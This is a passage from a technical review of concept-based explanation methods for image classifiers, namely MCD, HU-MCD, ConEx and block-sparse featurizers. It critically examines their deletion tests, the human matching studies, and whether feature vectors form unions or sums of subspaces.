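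*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) shows how much the choice of direction can matter. Its method chooses directions based on both how the feature vectors vary and how the network's output responds to them. In a VGG16, heatmaps based on one such direction scored 5.36 on a test that removes the highlighted patches, where lower is better. The first PCA direction scored 7.92, a random one 9.28, and the full feature space 5.97. A single direction can therefore keep the evidence for a class very well, although it doesn't divide that evidence into parts.

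### Broad concepts and orthogonal ones

K-means does better than SSC if judged only by the number of concepts, with 2.7 against 4.8. Vielhaben and colleagues still prefer SSC because the k-means concepts looked very broad and were difficult to distinguish. The average Grassmann distance between two concepts of a class supports their preference, at about 48° (0.83 radians) for k-means and 68° for SSC.

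The larger size of the k-means subspaces doesn't explain this, because two random 75-dimensional subspaces of ResNet50v2's feature space would be about 81° apart. A more likely reason is that k-means can separate faint and strong examples of the same pattern into two groups with nearly the same subspace. This result is the paper's best evidence for clustering by subspace.

A large distance between concepts doesn't make them meaningful, though, since random subspaces of the same size would be even further apart than SSC's. The paper also stresses that SSC's concepts have 41% fewer dimensions than those from k-means. Part of that difference probably arises because SSC divides the data into more groups, and smaller groups tend to need fewer dimensions. Summed over all concepts, the two methods use almost the same number of dimensions.

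The orthogonal variant of SSC, MCD-SSC-ortho, allows a cleaner comparison because its rotations change how the joint span is divided among the concepts but keep the span itself, the number of concepts and their dimensions the same. For a golden retriever, four of the five ordinary SSC concepts contributed noticeably to the class score, and the maps separated the head from the fur. With orthogonal concepts, only one contributed noticeably, and the maps no longer separated head from fur. PCA had the same problem.

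Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that orthogonality prevents concepts from reflecting their natural similarity. That is plausible, but both versions of SSC have 44 dimensions per concept, so the result concerns the angles between subspaces rather than the number of dimensions. The result may also depend on the order of the rotations, so a procedure that adjusted all the subspaces equally might give a different one.

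There is some evidence that several orthogonal concepts can be relevant at once, though it comes from a different network and layer than MCD's. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* also trains four orthogonal subspaces together, so that each holds a distinct part of the evidence for a class. On a version of the patch test that rewards parts in different places, these subspaces scored 2.81 in VGG16 (lower is better), compared with 4.07 for four random orthogonal subspaces and 5.97 with no division.

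Allowing any angle doesn't guarantee several relevant concepts either. Puścian removed SigLIP's six concepts one at a time and measured how much worse the probe became at finding labelled objects. For each type of object, a single concept dominated. The probe only has to separate an object from its surroundings, and one concept may do that more easily than it could recognise a class.

### Deleting concepts from the image

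Both papers also use a deletion test, called Smallest Destroying Concepts, which they take from earlier work on ACE. If a method has found the parts of an image that the network relies on, removing them should quickly ruin the prediction. For MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Assign each place in the image to the concept with the largest activation there, with the orthogonal complement as one of the candidates.
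2. Rank the resulting regions by their relevance for this image.
3. Erase the regions one at a time, most relevant first, and fill each hole with an inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. Leave the complement's region alone.
4. After each step, record the network's accuracy and the fraction of pixels erased.

Plotting accuracy against the number of pixels erased keeps a method with large regions from scoring better just by erasing more. ACE has no relevance score for single images, so its regions were ordered by their TCAV scores for the class.

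For PCA and the orthogonal version of SSC, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. Among the remaining methods, it fell most steeply for SSC, ahead of k-means and ACE. SSC also beat ACE in the earlier SSCCD experiment, on ResNet50's second-last block. Vielhaben and colleagues suspected that ACE's concepts didn't generalise, since they looked coherent on training images but appeared in only a fraction of the test images.

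Vielhaben and colleagues point out, however, that a method could get the steepest possible curve by putting the entire object into one concept, which would be no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore exclude methods with a single relevant concept before comparing the slopes. This is sensible, but the ranking then depends partly on a judgement about what makes an explanation useful.

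The rule in step 1 also puts single directions at a disadvantage. Suppose a feature vector has 10% of its squared length along the first PCA direction, 60% spread over the other 146, and 30% in the complement. The concepts together hold 70%, but the rule assigns the cell to the complement because it has the largest single part, so the test can never erase that cell. If we grouped the same directions into two concepts with 35% each, the cell would go to a concept instead. PCA's flat curve may therefore come from how the test assigns regions rather than from what the network uses. This can't be the whole explanation, because the orthogonal subspaces have 44 dimensions each and also gave a flat curve.

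A more basic limitation is that the test erases pixels and leaves the subspaces unchanged. Any method that picked out the same regions in the same order would get the same curve. Success shows that the maps point to important parts of the image, but not that the network treats each 44-dimensional subspace as a unit.

The way the holes are filled can change the outcome. In the SSCCD paper, Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers may depend strongly on this choice, but thought that the ranking of methods mostly would not. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), the same three researchers, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, found that the ranking of three popular heatmap methods did depend on it. They erased the most important regions first. Integrated Gradients ranked first when they filled the holes with pieces of random training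 images, and last when they used a diffusion model to fill them with plausible content.

To fix this, they erase the regions in both orders, most important first and least important first, and measure the gap between the two curves. This gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing parts of an image. The SSCCD and MCD tests used neither the reverse order nor a second way of filling the erased regions, so we don't know whether SSC would keep its lead.

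Blücher and colleagues also found that a ResNet50 trained with the newer recipe, the one used for ResNet50v2, often recognised the object even when large parts of the image were a flat colour. The standard ResNet50 was much worse at this. The SSCCD test used the standard network and the MCD test used the newer one, so their curves aren't comparable.

In an outside evaluation, Grobrügge and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same ten classes and added the reverse test, which starts from an empty image and reveals the most relevant concepts first. On the reverse test, ACE did little better than chance, while MCD came close to their own method, HU-MCD. But they also report that HU-MCD's curves got worse when they filled the hidden regions with grey instead of masking them inside the network, so the results depend on the method of removal for concepts as well as for heatmaps.

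*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) checks how well a simple model built from the concepts reproduces the network's output. MCD scores higher than ICE on some measures and lower on others. But the evaluation gives each basis vector its own importance, so it tests the directions that MCD finds and does not test how MCD groups them.

### What five concepts reveal about three networks

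The last MCD experiment uses the concepts to compare networks. Vielhaben and colleagues extracted five concepts for beach wagons from each of three:

| Network | Accuracy on the ten classes | η with five beach wagon concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ResNet50v2 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Swin-T | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The two ResNets have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The gap between them on beach wagons also appears in the average over the ten classes, where 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 covered less of the weight vector than three in ResNet50. Larger subspaces don't explain the difference, because both models had a similar total number of dimensions for a given number of concepts.

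It also weakens the conciseness result, which comes from ResNet50v2 alone. In ResNet50, three SSC concepts must already have an average η above 0.5, since even the five concepts for beach wagons in ResNet50v2 come close to that value. PCA might also need far fewer than 147 directions in ResNet50, but the paper doesn't report how many it needs.

Swin-T's score needs a different baseline because its feature space has only 768 dimensions. If its five concepts also had about 212 dimensions in total, a random subspace of that size would have an η of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the ResNets. Swin-T's 0.84 is still high, but some of it comes from the smaller feature space.

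Vielhaben and colleagues interpret the low η of ResNet50v2 as a sign that its feature space has a richer structure. The model's weight vectors may instead have more of their length in directions that images of the class barely use. The five concepts would miss much of what drives the prediction under the first explanation, but very little under the second. The complement's relevance on real images would help to distinguish the two, but the paper reports it only for individual examples.

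The paper is also inconsistent about how broad the concepts are. It first describes ResNet50's beach wagon concepts (car body, windows, roof, wheels and street) as narrower than those of the other two networks. Its summary then groups ResNet50 with Swin-T as having broad concepts and calls those of ResNet50v2 narrow. Both descriptions rest on the researchers' own impression of the most strongly activated images. So does the label "medium broad", which they give SSC's concepts when comparing them with those of k-means and PCA. That comparison covers three classes, and one of them, basketball, isn't among the ten used for the averages.

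## Can people recognise the concepts that it finds?

Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately don't try to make MCD's concepts resemble human ones. They could have guided the clustering with a few labelled concepts, but argue that this might make a network look more interpretable than it is. A network probably doesn't rely entirely on features that people would recognise, so a faithful account of it should include some that look strange. They accept that such concepts may confuse non-experts at first. They recommend MCD mainly for auditing models and scientific discovery, where they consider it crucial to capture what the model learned.

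Grobrügge and colleagues reply that explanations people struggle to understand may be of little practical use, and note that the MCD paper never measured how understandable its concepts are. Understandability matters because MCD returns subspaces without names, as Puścian also notes, so someone has to look at the example images and decide what each concept represents. Grobrügge and colleagues designed HU-MCD to make this easier while keeping MCD's mathematics, and they tested it on people.

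### Why MCD's maps are blurred

MCD shows a concept by highlighting part of an image, but it can't do so precisely. Each grid cell in ResNet50's last layer is 32 pixels wide. Suppose an emergency light 20 pixels wide activates only one cell. Bilinear upsampling gives the centre of that cell the full activation, which falls to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, 32 pixels away on each side. The light therefore appears as a soft patch 64 pixels wide, centred on the cell rather than the light. If the light lies on the border between two cells and activates both, the patch is 96 pixels wide.

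The patch can also be in the wrong place, because a cell over the road may respond to the tyre next to it. A finer grid would help, but it requires an earlier layer, where MCD's relevance formula doesn't apply.

### How HU-MCD finds its concepts

HU-MCD replaces the grid cells with regions that follow the outlines of things in the image:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a segmentation model that learned from masks annotated by people, divides 400 training images of a class into regions. HU-MCD uses the finest division available and ignores regions that cover less than 1% of the image.
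2. The network processes each region separately, with the rest of the image masked, and produces a feature vector for it.
3. Sparse subspace clustering groups these vectors. The number of groups is the average number of regions per image, and only groups with more than 50 regions count as concepts.
4. PCA gives each group a basis, and the orthogonal complement holds whatever the concepts leave out, as in MCD.
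5. For a new image, SAM finds the regions again. HU-MCD assigns each one to the concept with the largest activation and calculates its relevance from the class weights.

The second step is the hardest, because a convolutional network needs a full rectangular image as input. ACE fills the area around a segment with a plain colour and enlarges the segment to the full input size. Vielhaben and colleagues object that this produces images unlike any the network was trained on, can distort the segment's proportions and discards its scale.

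HU-MCD adapts an existing masking scheme that passes the mask through the network along with the image. After each layer, the scheme discards the values that depend only on the hidden area. At the edge of a region, a filter also needs values from just outside it, so the scheme fills this border with averages of neighbouring visible values.

Grobrügge and colleagues found that SAM's masks fit so tightly that the filling in the first layer could turn a tyre into a uniform patch without a visible outline. They therefore apply the first layer to the real image and begin masking after it, which reveals a narrow band of pixels around the region. The outline of a large region can also reveal what lies outside it. For example, the sky around an aeroplane has an aeroplane-shaped hole in it. If a region covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it by the width of the first layer's filters.

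Because the regions are processed separately, MCD's exact sum applies to each region on its own. The relevances for a tyre add up to the score, minus the bias, that the network gives the tyre alone. Adding or averaging the relevances over all the regions need not give the score of the whole image, because the non-linear layers may respond differently to a tyre alone and a tyre under a van. Grobrügge and colleagues say that the relevances recover the full class score, but they don't distinguish a region's score from the whole image's. We could still split the whole image's feature vector exactly among HU-MCD's subspaces, but we would need the coarse grid again to locate those relevances in the image.

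### The matching test

Grobrügge and colleagues recruited participants online to compare MCD, ACE and HU-MCD on the ten ImageNet classes from the MCD paper. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each represented by its ten most typical examples. Participants had to choose the concept that the highlighted region belonged to. They also marked which of the five concepts they could recognise and described each of those in one or two words.

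Forty-one people completed the study, which took about 30 minutes. Each answered 15 questions, one per method for each of five randomly chosen classes, with the methods in random order. They received £3 plus 3p for each correct answer.

| | MCD | ACE | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (chance: 20%) | 31.22% | 42.93% | 70.24% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 50.34% | 45.66% | 67.12% |
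| Recognisable and described differently from the others in the question | 38.43% | 37.83% | 61.03% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Each person answered five questions per method, giving 205 answers per method. Of these, 64 were correct for MCD, 88 for ACE and 144 for HU-MCD. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error for MCD is about six percentage points. HU-MCD's lead is far too large to be due to chance. ACE's lead over MCD in correct matches is less certain (p = 0.029), and the difference between them in recognisable concepts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

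### Recognisable, but too alike

People recognised about half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD's concepts being similar within a class. If three of the five candidate concepts for a golden retriever seem to show "dog fur", a participant can recognise each one and still have to guess which one a patch of fur belongs to.

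The descriptions support this. When the researchers counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the others in the same question, MCD's share fell by 11.91 points, so nearly a quarter of the MCD concepts that people recognised had the same description as another candidate. This compares with about 17% for ACE and 9% for HU-MCD.

The researchers also compared the meanings of the descriptions. They used GloVe, a table of word vectors in which related words point in similar directions, to turn each description into a vector, then took the cosine between pairs. Ideally, different people's descriptions of the same concept should be much more alike than descriptions of different concepts. For MCD, the two scores were close, at 0.41 for the same concept and 0.38 for different concepts. The gap was 0.10 for ACE and 0.21 for HU-MCD.

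This weakens the claim that MCD is concise. Its subspaces are 68° apart on average, but people may still not see a difference between the concepts.

### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers who ran the study also designed the winning method. That alone doesn't make the result wrong, but several of their choices affect how much readers can rely on it.

Each question needed five candidates, so Grobrügge and colleagues made MCD produce at least five concepts per class. MCD averaged 4.8 per class in the original experiments, so some classes would normally have had fewer than five. Forcing an extra split in those classes could easily create two concepts that look alike.

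MCD's candidates may also have been harder to tell apart. For each method, the researchers kept up to ten of the most influential concepts per class and drew five at random for each question. If MCD had only five concepts for a class, all five appeared in every question, including the one most easily confused with the right answer. With ten, the most confusable one would appear in only four questions out of nine. But ten concepts must divide a class more finely than five, which should make them harder to distinguish, so the net effect is unclear.

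Participants could pick up to three candidates or none, but the paper doesn't explain how multiple picks were scored. If an answer counted as correct whenever the right concept was among the picks, someone who always guessed three would be right 60% of the time, and MCD's 31% might reflect no understanding. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably raised all three averages slightly.

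The study's most important limitation is that HU-MCD differs from MCD both in how it finds concepts and in how it displays them. A participant who sees a sharply outlined wheel has an easier task than one who sees a soft patch over a wheel, even if the underlying subspaces are the same. A simple way to separate the two effects, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to keep MCD's subspaces but display them with SAM's regions, giving each region to the MCD concept with the highest average activation there.

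Including non-negative matrix factorisation in the comparison could have helped to show how much the coarse grid matters, because that method also locates its concepts by grid cell. Grobrügge and colleagues did not include it, although people in the earlier study that inspired theirs, by Zhang and colleagues, found its concepts easier to interpret than those from PCA.

### A second study, with another rival

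In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test with 58 people and five randomly selected ImageNet classes, again to promote a new method. MCD came last in matching with 34.32%, behind ACE with 58.47% and ConEx with 72.13%. MCD's concepts were again more recognisable than ACE's, at 62.28% compared with 49.51%, while ConEx reached 70.48%. In both studies, people often recognised MCD's concepts but couldn't reliably match regions to them.

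The p-values in this second study are puzzling, however. ACE's lead over MCD in matching is twice as large as in the first study and comes from more people, so its p-value should be much smaller, but it is 0.028, almost the same as before. Similarly, MCD's lead over ACE in recognisable concepts grew from 5 points to 13, but the p-value fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. Either the answers varied far more between people than in the first study, or some of the reported numbers are wrong. It would be unwise to treat this as a strong replication until someone has checked the data.

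Elisha and colleagues didn't test HU-MCD, and no later study seems to have repeated its 70% result. Their method, ConEx, is a useful comparison because it relies even more on human categories. A language model first generates attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a segmentation model then locates them in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and whose regions cover enough of the object. It represents each attribute by a single direction, the average feature vector of 100 regions that show it minus the average of 100 regions that show other concepts.

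ConEx, which uses one dimension per concept, scored about as well as HU-MCD. This suggests that people recognise HU-MCD's concepts mainly because of the image regions, and that using several dimensions per concept makes little difference. But ACE also uses segments and single directions, and it did much worse in both studies, so the quality of the segments probably matters too.

### Did readability cost faithfulness?

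Grobrügge and colleagues also checked whether HU-MCD still identifies what the network relies on. They ran the deletion test and its reverse, the insertion test, on 50 validation images from each of the ten classes.

HU-MCD did best on both tests, although MCD nearly matched it at some points. Elisha and colleagues ran similar tests on 1,000 images from 100 classes and also found that MCD did better than ACE.

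Some of HU-MCD's lead may come from its masking. Grobrügge and colleagues repeated its tests with two simpler ways of hiding the rest of the image. Both filled it with grey, but one left the region at its original size, while the other cropped and enlarged it, as ACE does. Both did clearly worse than masking inside the network, and by about the same amount. This surprised the researchers, because a small region left at its original size makes the network's input almost entirely grey. They concluded that enlarging a region does comparable harm by changing its scale and proportions. For MCD and ACE, they followed the original implementations, so the three curves may partly compare ways of hiding pixels instead of ways of finding concepts.

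*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests for similar reasons. There is no agreed way to remove a concept without disturbing others, and the altered images may be so unusual that the network's response to them means little. The paper's own test uses a simple model built from the concepts to predict the network's output. It leaves out the orthogonal complement because users couldn't interpret it. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual class probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

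On a ResNet-50 retrained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class, HU-MCD had an error of 0.384 and MCD 0.426. With more concepts, both improved, but MCD overtook HU-MCD. HU-MCD therefore seems more faithful than MCD only when explanations use few concepts. A sparse autoencoder had a much lower error than either, at 0.195.

The completeness score η looks better for HU-MCD than for MCD, but it is hard to interpret. Grobrügge and colleagues report 11 to 20 clusters per class, with η between 0.65 for airliners and 0.79 for police vans. The averages are about 14 clusters and an η of 0.70, compared with 4.8 concepts for an η of at least 0.5 in the MCD paper. HU-MCD covers more of the weight vector but gives users about three times as many concepts to read.

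It also isn't clear how much of the increase comes from better concepts, because the paper doesn't report how many dimensions the concepts have. If they averaged 44 dimensions, as in MCD, they would have about 640 in total, and even a random subspace of that size would have an η of 0.31. The classes with the most clusters, police van and beach wagon, have two of the three highest scores, as we would expect if the number of dimensions strongly affected the score.

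### Whose categories are they?

Grobrügge and colleagues say SAM makes the concepts easier to tell apart because it learned from masks made by people. But Vielhaben and colleagues would object that SAM's regions don't depend on the network being explained. They criticised ACE's segments for the same reason, since such segments may not be meaningful to the network. HU-MCD clusters the regions' feature vectors, so the network affects which regions are grouped together but not where their boundaries lie.

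Suppose a network recognises vans by the dark band where the tyres, the underbody and the shadow on the road meet. SAM would probably divide this band into tyres, van and road. HU-MCD might then report a tyre concept with high relevance, and a user would find it convincing, although the network doesn't detect tyres separately from the rest of the band. MCD's grid cells ignore object boundaries, so they could capture the whole band, but people might struggle to name it.

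Very small features can be lost too. At the network's input size, 1% of an image is a square about 22 pixels wide, so the emergency light in the earlier example would be too small to count as a separate region. The 50-region minimum also removes patterns that are rare in the training images. A pattern that appears once per image has to occur in more than one in eight images to be kept.

HU-MCD can also find concepts that aren't part of the object being classified. For tailed frogs, one of its concepts was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. An auditor would want to find accidental associations like this, and this one is easier to notice when the map shows a clearly outlined hand. The concept's relevance would then indicate whether the network uses the hands to recognise frogs.

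The matching test can't settle the dispute, because it measures whether people can sort image regions, not whether they learn anything true about the network. We could cut images into regions with SAM, group the regions by a different network's features, and probably still get groups that people match well. Neither study included such a control. A more informative test would measure how well people can use the concepts to predict what the network will do with new images, especially those it gets wrong. If HU-MCD's users predicted the network's mistakes better than MCD's users, the extra readability would be worth having. If they found the concepts easier to name but predicted no better, that would support the worry that readable concepts make a network look more interpretable than it is.

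## What if one place in an image carries several concepts at once?

A patch of woollen jumper in sunlight shows both a texture and a kind of lighting, but MCD's clustering step puts the patch's feature vector into a single group. This may be a mistake if networks build feature vectors by adding concepts together, as several newer methods assume.

### Union or sum

Imagine a toy network with four channels, which respond to wool, metal, sunlight and shade. The texture concept is the plane spanned by the first two channels, and the lighting concept is the plane spanned by the last two.

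In a union of subspaces, every feature vector lies in one plane or the other, like (2, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 3). In a sum, a vector can have a part in each plane, like (2, 1, 1, 3). The union contains only the two planes, while the sum fills the whole four-dimensional space.

SSC expects a union. Four patches show what can happen when it gets sums instead:

- wool in sunlight: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- wool in shade: (1, 0, 0, 1)
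- metal in sunlight: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- metal in shade: (0, 1, 0, 1)

Wool in sunlight equals wool in shade plus metal in sunlight minus metal in shade. This is the only combination of the three that works, and the same is true for each of the other patches. Every pair therefore has an affinity of 2, so the graph has no weak links to cut. The eigenvalues of its Laplacian are 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which indicates one group, so the clustering identifies neither texture nor lighting as a concept.

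With more data, SSC might find the wrong structure. Patches of wool in sunlight can vary in the strength of both concepts, but they all lie in the plane of the first and third channels, so SSC may group them together. It would then return four concepts: wool in sunlight, wool in shade, metal in sunlight and metal in shade. Each of these planes shares a line with two of the others. The four planes have eight dimensions in total, but the space has only four, so MCD couldn't split a new vector among them uniquely.

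### How far the objection reaches

Fel and colleagues argue that SSC's affinity matrix relies on each point belonging to exactly one subspace. They say a point in the sum of several subspaces breaks the matrix, or "at least alters what it can be taken to mean". This qualification is fair because, in the example, the affinities still correctly show which patches help to build which others, but no longer show which concept a patch belongs to.

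Fel and colleagues extend the objection to MCD, which they describe as assigning each vector to a single subspace rather than to a sum of several. The objection applies to the clustering that finds the subspaces, but not to how MCD decomposes a new image, when it splits each feature vector among all the concepts and the complement. Given the correct two planes, it would split the vector for wool in sunlight into (1, 0, 0, 0) for texture and (0, 0, 1, 0) for lighting.

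Still, the clustering and the later split in MCD rest on different assumptions. Vielhaben and colleagues introduce SSC as a method for points on a union of subspaces. If feature vectors lay on a union of independent subspaces, the split would give each vector only one non-zero part. The split is useful only when vectors mix concepts, and then the clustering's assumption fails.

The damage depends on how evenly the concepts mix. If the texture part of each vector is much longer than the lighting part, SSC can treat the lighting as noise and group the patches by texture. Because lighting varies within each texture group, PCA may then add a lighting direction to every group's basis. Such shared directions would make MCD's split unstable. A user could look for them by finding the direction in which two concepts are closest and checking which images vary along it.

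Most of the concepts that Vielhaben and colleagues name, such as tyres, windows and streets, can fill a grid cell by themselves. A method that assigns each cell to only one concept might miss concepts like lighting, which always appears with something that is lit.

There is good evidence that the vision model DINOv3 represents lighting separately. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around them. They found one subspace that tracked how much sunlight reached the object and another that tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both responded on all twelve objects. A patch of a sunlit cow therefore carries at least a lighting concept as well as whatever identifies the cow.

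### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues found these subspaces with block-sparse featurizers, which assume sums from the start. A featurizer is a trained model that rewrites an activation as a combination of simpler parts. In this case, the assumed model is

φ = m₁ + m₂ + … + noise,

with one term for each concept present. Each term is a point in its concept's low-dimensional subspace, and only a few of the many possible concepts are present in any one vector.

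The featurizer learns a dictionary of blocks, each a small set of directions that spans one candidate concept. For a new vector, it computes a list of coordinates for every block, keeps the k blocks whose lists have the largest norms, and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the contributions of the blocks it kept. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this sum as close as possible to the original vector.

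Suppose three blocks have the coordinates (3, −3), (4, 0) and (1, 2). Their norms are 4.2, 4 and 2.2, so with k = 2 the featurizer keeps both coordinates of the first two blocks. An SAE that could keep only two separate numbers would keep the 4 and one coordinate of the first block, losing half of the strongest concept. Rotating the directions within a block doesn't change its norm, so it doesn't affect which blocks the featurizer keeps.

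Fel and colleagues derive this kind of sparsity from a simple probability model. Each block is present with probability p, in which case its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The most probable explanation of φ is then the one that minimises

½|φ − φ̂|² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p),

where φ̂ is the reconstruction. Each extra block costs λ, however its coordinates are arranged, so it has to improve the reconstruction enough to pay for itself. Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, and the three variants approximate it differently:

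- **Vanilla** learns one linear map to compute the coordinates and a separate one to rebuild the vector, and keeps the k largest blocks.
- **Grassmannian** also keeps the k largest, but makes the directions within each block orthonormal and computes the coordinates by projecting φ onto each block, multiplied by one learned scale.
- **Group Lasso** has no fixed k. It shortens every block's coordinates by a learned threshold and removes blocks that are shorter than the threshold. With a threshold of 2, a block of norm 5 shrinks to 3 and one of norm 1.5 disappears.

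The Grassmannian variant projects onto each block separately, so it counts shared directions twice if the active blocks aren't orthogonal. MCD's joint split avoids this double counting. Fel and colleagues expect concepts that occur together to have nearly orthogonal subspaces, because training favors limiting interference between them. The dog's head and flank in MCD's setting may be a counterexample.

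For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues trained block-sparse featurizers with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks on images of all kinds, whereas MCD finds about five concepts for one class. The featurizers' concepts don't all have to fit into feature space side by side, because only the few that are active at once have to be separable. A featurizer splits a vector into parts and a remaining error that add up to the original, so MCD's relevance formula would also work for block-sparse featurizers at the last layer of a ResNet.

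### Recovering known sums

To test whether these methods recover the right concepts, Fel and colleagues generated vectors from 128 known factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the factors were single directions, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices in two or three dimensions. Each vector was the sum of four randomly chosen factors, with no noise. They trained the methods on 300,000 vectors and tested them on another 100,000.

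For each factor, the researchers picked the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence. They then measured R², the fraction of the variance in the factor's contribution that this block reproduced by itself:

| Method | R² as designed | R² after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three variants) | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
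| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Reconstruction from the true subspaces | 0.99 | – |

The researchers allowed the SAE as many directions as each factor needed, so a limit of one direction per factor does not explain its low score. SMixAE, a recent method that also uses multi-dimensional units, improved when the researchers let its coordinates be negative and selected the largest blocks for each vector.

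The comparison didn't include MCD or SSC, but we'd expect both to struggle. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four factors from 128, so fewer than 3% of the training vectors would share their exact combination with another. The factors also have about 240 dimensions in total, so MCD's split wouldn't be unique even with the correct subspaces. But MCD isn't designed to find 128 concepts at once, and a fairer test would use a few factors that fit into the space.

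Fel and colleagues generated the test data from the model their featurizers assume. They also reported each method at its best settings, and the Vanilla variant did best with k = 4, the true number of active factors. The test shows that block-sparse featurizers can recover sums when the data contain them, but not that a network's feature vectors are sums.

### Learning from one subspace, reading as a sum

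The result for the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is the most relevant to MCD. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply this older statistical method to language models. It assumes that each activation comes from one of many regions:

φ = μ + Wz + noise,

where μ is the region's centre, the columns of W span its local subspace and z gives the position within it. The method learns all the regions together. For a new activation, it calculates the probability of each region and reconstructs the activation as the average over regions, weighted by these probabilities.

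Averaging the regions' reconstructions, weighted by probability, doesn't recover the sum of two concepts. Suppose one region covers wool and another covers sunlight, both centred on the origin. For wool in sunlight, (1, 0, 1, 0), their reconstructions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). If each region has probability ½, the average is (½, 0, ½, 0), which contains each concept at only half strength. This happens because the probabilities represent uncertainty about which one region is right, so they can't represent both being right.

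To fix this, Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but changed how they decomposed each vector. They chose the few subspaces that best fitted the vector and split it among them by joint least squares, which raised R² from 0.38 to 0.88. They call this a heuristic because it contradicts the assumption the method used to learn the subspaces.

Yet MCD similarly learns subspaces as if each vector belonged to only one, then splits new vectors among them jointly. The score of 0.88 is indirect evidence for MCD, because it suggests that a method that assigns each vector to one subspace can still learn usable subspaces from mixed vectors. The evidence is limited because the mixture learns its subspaces by a different procedure from SSC. Fel and colleagues also describe an optional step that retrains the subspaces on sums, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from that step.

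A method that does poorly on synthetic sums can still do well on a real network. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then tested whether changing selected parts of an activation would change one particular fact the model was using, such as a city's continent. MFA beat SAEs on all eight combinations of task and model, for example by 85.7% to 71.7% for continents in Gemma. It was also better at steering in most settings.

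The researchers also judged what fraction of each decomposition was interpretable, weighting the parts by length, and got 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs. The comparison is uneven because MFA has only two parts to interpret, a centre and an offset, while SAEs have many features. The judging also differed, since people judged the offsets by comparing nearby examples, while a language model judged the SAE features against existing descriptions.

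Success on these tasks shows that the toy ranking doesn't necessarily hold for other data. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, would poorly suit language or video. But success doesn't prove that each activation belongs to one region. The fact-changing test could select parts from several regions, so it didn't check that assumption.

### Subspaces that carry relevance

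*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* divides feature space into orthogonal subspaces, so every vector is the sum of its projections onto them. It chooses the subspaces by how much they contribute to the prediction, rather than by clustering.

The calculation needs two vectors for each place in an image. One is the feature vector φ, and the other is a context vector c, which describes how the network's output responds to each channel. The relevance of a subspace with the orthonormal basis U is

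R = (Uᵀφ)·(Uᵀc).

At the last layer of a ResNet, c can be the class weights w, and for orthogonal concepts the formula gives the same relevances as MCD. At earlier layers, c comes from an attribution method.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of φcᵀ + cφᵀ. If c were equal to φ, this would be PCA without centring.

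A two-channel example shows how PCA and PRCA differ. Let φ = (3, 1) and c = (0, 1), so the stronger channel has no effect on the network's output. PCA gives the direction of φ, which has a relevance of 1, the same as the whole vector. PRCA gives (0.58, 0.81), which is closer to the channel that affects the output and has a relevance of 2.08. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −1.08, so PRCA has separated evidence for the class from evidence against it. This may explain why a single PRCA direction scored slightly better than the full feature space in the VGG16 heatmap test.

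Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) looks for several subspaces at once. It ignores negative relevance and averages the positive values in two steps. The first step averages over the sampled vectors and gives large values more weight, so each subspace specialises in examples where it is highly relevant. The second step averages over the subspaces in a way that favours balanced scores. For instance, two subspaces with scores of 8 and 0 get a combined score of 2, while two with scores of 4 each get 4.

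On the VGG16 patch test, DRSA scored 2.81 and random subspaces scored 4.07 (lower is better). A version of DRSA that used φ in place of c scored 3.20, and groups of channels chosen by Network Dissection scored 3.36. Most of DRSA's gain over random subspaces therefore came from structure in the feature vectors, and the network's response added less. In NFNet-F0, a more recent network, DRSA and the φ version tied at 1.96.

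### Why orthogonality helped here and hurt MCD

Because DRSA's subspaces are orthogonal, their relevances add up to the original total without a joint split across the subspaces. Orthogonality also ensures that no subspace has negative relevance if the context vector is a positive multiple of φ. MCD's relevances add up exactly whatever the angles between its concepts, so making them orthogonal would help less.

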